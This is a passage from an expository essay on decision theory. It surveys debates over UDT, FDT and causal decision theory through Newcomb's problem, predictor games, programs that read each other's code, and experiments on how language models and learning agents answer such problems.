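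Slepnev published the problem, along with a formal version, in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The agent checks proofs up to a much greater length than the predictor does, but the predictor has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor knows that the agent will find out how much is in the opaque box, say X dollars, and so will prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. The agent would one-box only if it had also proved that one-boxing yields more than X + 1,000. But then it would have proved two different payoffs for the action it takes, which a consistent system can't do. So the predictor forecasts two-boxing.

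Some commenters thought the problem was unfair or badly posed. One said that a predictor should have access only to the agent's strategy and not to the decision theory behind it. Another called the extra axiom an unfair advantage, because if an agent and a predictor each had such an axiom about the other, both would be inconsistent. That may count against the formal version, but Drescher's original story needs only a predictor that relies on a good general understanding of how the agent thinks, which is a fairly natural way to predict someone.

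Whether an agent one-boxes can depend on the proof systems that it and the predictor use, as well as on their computing power. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two cases using Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. When the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that it one-boxes exactly when the predictor's system proves that it does. It one-boxes and gets the million. When they swap systems, the agent can still calculate the forecast but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and it two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty. A commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right for an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor, but still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing and can't prove that it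 would yield a million.

One remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before it computes the forecast. Abram Demski develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and applies the policy to what it learns. At the early stage, the forecast is still uncertain and depends on the policy, so the agent picks one-boxing. The predictor can simulate this short stage, so it fills the box. When the agent later works out that the box is full, it one-boxes anyway. In effect, it doesn't update on its own calculations, just as a UDT agent doesn't update on observations.

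Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick". The early stage must be long enough for the probabilities to make sense but short enough that the agent hasn't yet worked out the forecast. He has no principled way to choose its length. The agent is also stuck with its policy even if it would find a better one with more thought.

The method also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment, but not if the agent crosses because that looked best. By another argument from Löb's theorem, the agent eventually proves that it shouldn't cross. A shorter early stage only delays this proof, because the agent gets more time to think in each successive problem.

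The same post gives a partial answer to Drescher. Demski argues that for an agent inside a problem, there is no obvious sense in which things could have been different. The agent can find one by reasoning from an earlier stage, when it knew less, but different stages give different answers, and none is uniquely correct. If so, UDT's verdict on Agent Simulates Predictor depends on the stage from which the agent chooses.

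### Winning and rationality

A philosopher could accept all these proofs and still deny that one-boxing is rational. The standard defense of two-boxing is that the predictor rewards irrational people, so it is no surprise that they get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this defense in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their theory, FDT, tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results, and like UDT it one-boxes. They admit that some problems are rigged. A predictor could reward only people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no argument for "alphabetical decision theory". But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what agents will do, however they reach their decisions, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

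The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he explains why its argument didn't convince him. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT says to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

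Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. With transparent boxes, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who see the same contents. One-boxers do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count that, but he doesn't think it makes the agent's choice rational. The best design also depends on the environment, because somebody might set out to punish FDT agents. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would cooperate with its twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma but two-box in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never comes up.

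Schwarz's technical complaint is harder to set aside. FDT requires an agent to work out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and the paper doesn't explain how to do that. If we reason from the false assumption as in a proof by contradiction, everything follows, including that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty and would also contain a million. Slepnev's agents face the same difficulty with spurious proofs. Playing chicken solves it for an agent with an oracle in a simple world, but this falls far short of the general account that Schwarz asks for.

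Will MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019. Demski describes MacAskill's view as close to one that would reconcile UDT with CDT and EDT by treating them as answering different questions. On that reconciling view, UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and EDT identify the best act.

### Advice and design

Demski rejects this truce in *Coherent Care* (2026), which distinguishes two ways of judging a decision theory. On the advice view, we ask what an agent with certain beliefs and available actions should do now. On the design view, we ask how well a decision procedure does when it is put into a problem. The outcome may depend on what the procedure would choose in several different situations, as it does when a predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but it can't depend on the procedure's source code. That excludes Schwarz's example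 of someone who punishes agents for using FDT, unless the punishment depends on what they would choose.

Demski prefers the design view because it shows when an agent couldn't be in the problem as described. In the Smoking Lesion, a CDT agent that knows it follows CDT also knows that it will smoke. It then has to doubt either that the statistics about smokers are correct or that they apply to it. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for an agent when the agent's beliefs in that problem match what happens, and he thinks it unfair to fault an agent for a bad choice based on wrong information. David Lewis wanted decision theory to also advise people who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent would build in that flaw on purpose.

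Whether this favors UDT depends on how strictly we define calibration. Demski's looser definition lets a predictor consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box even if the box will never be full. Under that definition, UDT has the highest average payoff, and one-boxing wins with transparent boxes. The stricter definition requires an agent in the predictor's hypothetical to know that its situation might be hypothetical. An agent that updates then has the information it needs to choose well, so UDT loses much of its advantage. Demski favors the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine deciding that both cover the same ones. His argument therefore doesn't refute someone who starts from the advice view. His further argument to them is that an agent is a set of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set those decisions against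 one another.

The design view also shows a drawback of UDT, which needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs, though CDT also needs causal information. For any problem that meets the looser definition, some UDT procedure does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them, so the designer has to choose a prior. Demski asks, for example, which mathematical truths it should already contain. That choice decides the outcome in Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent whose prior already includes the forecast takes both boxes.

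*In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) warns that a UDT agent with a broad prior probably won't learn, because some of the strange possibilities in that prior will lead it to obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A commenter asked why this is a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might also avoid apples all its life in the hope of a reward after death. One difference is that the Bayesian can discard a god once the evidence rules it out, while a UDT agent that learns it is in a world without the god still gives full weight to the worlds where the god exists and rewards it for what it does here. Demski suggests that an agent's state could include both its prior and its updated beliefs, which might allow it to revise the prior when it discovers possibilities it had never considered.

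## Building agents that face predictors or copies, from the 2009 discussion to 2026

A designer who wants an agent to win the million can build it to follow UDT, or build a CDT agent with access to its own code and let it repair itself. In 2009, commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* discussed how much this self-repair would achieve.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

As with any commitment, the timing matters. If Omega has not yet examined the agent, CDT recommends editing the agent to take only the opaque box, but it doesn't recommend the edit once Omega has examined it. The edited agent therefore one-boxes with every predictor that examines it after the edit and two-boxes with those that examined it before, even if it opens the boxes years later.

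One commenter suggested describing the result as a TDT agent with odd preferences, which prefers $1,000 in Newcomb problems "set before midnight October 15, 2060" or a similar date. Another saw no point in this, arguing that an agent that keeps leaving with $1,000 is losing, and that the word "preference" becomes useless if it covers such losses.

Dai reached a similar agent in another way, using a thought experiment in which Omega asks two people, Alice and Bob, to design an AI each. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and Counterfactual Mugging alone, then play each other once in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither AI can see the other's code. Dai thought that Alice and Bob would both want their AIs to defect, and would have to add an exception to TDT or UDT to make them do so.

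To avoid exceptions, Dai tried out a design whose only rule is to do what its creator would want. For any input, the AI works out which output its creator would have written for it in a complete table of inputs and outputs, given unlimited time and the creator's own decision theory. Dai conjectured that if the creator used TDT, this "exceptionless" AI would be equivalent to a TDT agent. If the creator used CDT, the AI would one-box, because what the creator writes in the table affects later predictions. It would also defect against the other AI, because writing "defect" in one table does not affect what is written in the other.

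| | Omega examined the agent before its creation or edit | Omega examines it afterwards | Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unable to edit itself | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| Exceptionless AI with a CDT creator | Two boxes | One box | Defects |
| UDT from the start | One box | One box | Cooperates if that makes the other's cooperation likely enough |

The date of the prediction makes no difference to a UDT agent, provided the prediction depended on what the agent's algorithm would return. For example, the predictor could have worked from the agent's blueprints.

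### Paying to lose

A CDT agent that hasn't edited itself in time can lose money as well as miss out on a prize. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take.

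Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has an even chance or better of holding $3. CDT values buying that box at

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more,

and so it buys. But whichever box the buyer takes, the seller foresaw the choice with probability 0.75, so the average result is

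0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The agent accepts this second figure as soon as it has paid. EDT and UDT compare −$0.25 with zero beforehand and buy nothing.

The loss becomes certain if the seller adds one more offer. She predicts the agent's choice on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent expects that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the agent can't bind itself on Monday, but being able to wouldn't help. The prediction would already have been made, so the agent would commit to buying whichever box seemed more likely to be full. To avoid the loss, it would have to modify itself before the prediction on Sunday.

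The seller doesn't need to be a good predictor either. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, buying one of them still has an expected value of at least $0.05, but the buyer loses about $0.055 on average.

A defender of CDT can reply that the buyer should toss a coin the seller can't predict. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and a seller who sees the buyer toss one could empty the boxes. This defense is even weaker for a deterministic program, since a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly. Schwarz was content to build a CDT agent because he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never comes up. This case is harder to dismiss as rare, because the seller profits by setting it up.

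### Copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

A predictor that runs the agent's code is hard to distinguish from a second copy of the agent, so the reasoning behind one-boxing carries over to games between copies. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

CDT defects, since that gains a point whatever the other player does. If the players are exact copies with identical inputs, the world program calls S twice on the same input and gets the same answer both times. Returning "cooperate" yields 2 points and returning "defect" yields 1, so UDT cooperates. The copy's move plays the same role in this program as Omega's forecast does in Newcomb's problem. EDT also cooperates, because the agent's choice is evidence about the copy's.

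If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability a, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth a + 3(1 − a), or 3 − 2a, so cooperating is better only when a is above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, one-boxing is better even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

Alice's AI and Bob's AI are not copies, and the 2009 thread never settled what they should do. One commenter argued that two equally skilled designers in symmetrical positions are looking for the same winning move, so their decisions are related. Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him program his AI to defect. If everyone else's AI cooperates, he will "take everyone else's lunch money". The reply was that he just got lucky and nobody could imitate him on purpose, because deciding to have such a lesion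 is already deciding to defect.

That reply works only if the designers' decisions depend on one another. Two agents that run the same algorithm on different data, including different goals, may reach different answers. Neal thinks human players are in roughly this position and should defect if they care only about the stated payoffs.

### Mostly cooperators, and a few defectors

Dai returned to the lucky defector in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). In the example, random pairs from a population play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Most members use TDT or UDT, a few use CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. *Newcomblike decision problems*, on the online reference work Arbital, lists a similar tournament with 99 agents that use theories like UDT and one that uses CDT.

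With the payoffs above, 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, the averages are:

| | Against a UDT agent (90%) | Against a CDT agent (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent, if UDT agents cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| CDT agent, if UDT agents cooperate | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Any agent, if everyone defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The UDT agents make the best choice open to them. They all run the same algorithm, so if one defected they all would, and each would get 1 instead of 1.8. The CDT agents still do better. If q is the share of UDT agents, the UDT agents average 2q and the CDT agents average 1 + 2q, a margin of 1 for any mixture in which the UDT agents cooperate.

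This is a problem for anyone who defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers get rich. Here the CDT agents are richer, and a single newcomer whose choice had no bearing on anyone else's would do best to follow CDT too. If agents imitated the more successful type, the CDT share would grow until q fell below one half. UDT agents would then do better by defecting, and everybody would get 1. A defender of UDT can say that the CDT agents benefit from other agents' cooperation and would get only 1 in a population of their own. But that reply doesn't settle which kind of agent a designer should build for a population that already exists.

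### Programs that read each other's code

The CDT agents prosper because nobody can identify them. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the opposite case, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it moves. They checked their results with Lean, software that verifies proofs.

One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but they defect if their texts differ by even one character.

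DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same theorem that earlier let an agent's own reasoning lead it to take $5 instead of $10. DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting.

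CupodBot, by contrast, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the maximum proof length. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, which turns each program into the other and leaves every proof the same length. The two must therefore make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will.

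Reading the code helps only if it reveals what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are the same as in the ordinary game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides therefore defect. This result applies to Alice and Bob, because their AIs hide their code.

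### Agents that learn

None of the agents described so far had to discover that it was in a Newcomb-like problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can represent several possible worlds without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best worst case.

In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Because the large prize is ten times the small one, one-boxing again has the higher expected reward when accuracy is above 55%. The agent compared a range of policies at each accuracy and chose the best. It took both boxes below the threshold and one box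 above it, and its rewards over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum.

The designers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It one-boxed because it evaluated whole policies and accounted for the predictor reading them. Aryal and colleagues didn't run CDT or EDT agents in this test, but they argue that CDT would two-box and that EDT would one-box for the wrong reason.

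The experiments did test classical Bayesian agents on a different problem, in which the option with the higher reward was sometimes a trap that could lose the agent 1,000 points. When traps were common and the Bayesian agent expected them, it behaved almost exactly like the new agent. When it wrongly expected traps to be rare, it hit a catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the new agent. In mostly safe worlds, the new agent's caution gave it a median loss of 39.6 points relative to the best policy, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

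An agent that learns by trial and error may have trouble learning to one-box. Aryal and colleagues cite a result by James Bell and others about agents that learn a value for each action in such problems. These agents can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent takes its own policy as given. One-boxing does not meet this condition, because an agent that nearly always takes one box usually finds it full, so whenever it tries taking both, it gets an extra dollar and learns to take both more often. The predictor then leaves the box empty more often.

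*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that training had a similar effect on a large language model, Kimi K2.6. The model played Prisoner's Dilemmas after being told that its opponent was another instance of itself. For each prompt, the experimenters generated 16 answers and scored each by its average points against the other 15. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. In any group that contains both cooperation and defection, those are the defections, even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

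After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory in an open-ended question. In 20 tries before training, it never called cooperating with a twin irrational, and afterwards it did so 18 times. The experimenters chose a simple setup to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. The result shows that a training method that treats other copies' choices as fixed, much as CDT does, can change the model's stated philosophy as well as its play.

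### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

To measure that change, the experimenters used part of DTBench, a question set that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions on Newcomb-like problems, each with a correct answer, and 130 on a model's own views. Before training, Kimi agreed with EDT and not CDT on many of those 130 questions. Training moved 24 answers from EDT to CDT and two the other way.

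*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether signs of similarity make models cooperate. One of the trickier questions it includes is whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An EDT agent might well buy one, because it would take both boxes if it saw the million but only one if it couldn't look. A UDT agent has no use for the mask because it would take only one box even if it saw the million.

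*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports that the 2024 work found more capable models were more inclined to one-box.

That post describes an informal test in which seven leading models all took one box. Those that answered the Smoking Lesion problem chose to smoke, which fits UDT better than simple EDT. When the tester cut the big prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The post treats continuing to take one box as the more principled response, but this seems mistaken. With prizes of $1,001 and $1,000, the threshold for one-boxing rises to about 99.95% for both UDT and EDT, so a UDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor should switch.

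It is also hard to know how much the models are repeating what they have read. In a similar test from 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, no model cited FDT or UDT, but a commenter noticed that some called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong writers do.

### How a real predictor could work

Neal argues that somebody with enough money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today with a modestly accurate predictor, though many philosophers have assumed that nobody will ever face it. The predictor sorts people into categories and learns how often each category one-boxes by testing a sample of people. It has to convince them that they are already playing for real against a proven predictor, which means faking a track record.

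In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that guesses the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The predictor makes these rates equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first. It is then right about 77% of both groups, far above the accuracy required for EDT to recommend taking one box.

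A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that such accuracy is realistic. They told 40 people, who had just answered dozens of questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, that a program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed. Of the participants, 65% took one box, and a simple rule based on their earlier answers would have predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the rule was tested on the same 40 people it was derived from.

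Neal would take both boxes against a predictor of this kind. A UDT agent's choice depends on where the statistics come from. If they reflect only upbringing or height, the agent's algorithm has no influence on the forecast, and the agent also takes both boxes. If many people in the sample reasoned just as the agent does, the algorithm's output has consequences for their choices too, and so for the forecast. Nobody has a good way to determine how much reasoning two people must share for this to happen.

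Neal argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. He argues that a participant then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Their choice may therefore cause the predictor to fill the box, so even CDT recommends one-boxing. This assumes that a simulated mind would be conscious and would care how much money the real person gets.

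Software is much easier to simulate, since anyone with a program's code can run it. Companies usually run language models with some randomness, so repeated runs show how likely each answer is, but not which one the model will give next. A seller with a copy of the model could still easily reach the 55% accuracy that is enough to profit from a CDT buyer, if the model favored one box.

### Dai's doubts

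By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a mistake in presenting FDT, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this line of thought reveals new problems.

The post lists seven of them, including the mixed population. Another is how to define what would follow if an algorithm returned something it doesn't return, which Drescher had asked about in 2010. A third concerns agents that race to make commitments before their rivals do. If thinking about a rival's likely commitment can put an agent at a disadvantage, it may do better to commit before thinking very much, and nobody knows how to make an agent suitably updateless about its own calculations. Dai adds that game theory in general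 is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

The remaining three concern what UDT takes for granted. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent caring especially about oneself. People do seem to care especially about themselves, but such values are unstable. Someone about to be copied might want both copies to do well, while each copy afterwards would favor itself. UDT also treats different ways of reasoning about which observer one is as differences in preference, without explaining where those preferences come from. Finally, it assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should judge whether someone else's decision depends on theirs.

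Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and was "not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track".
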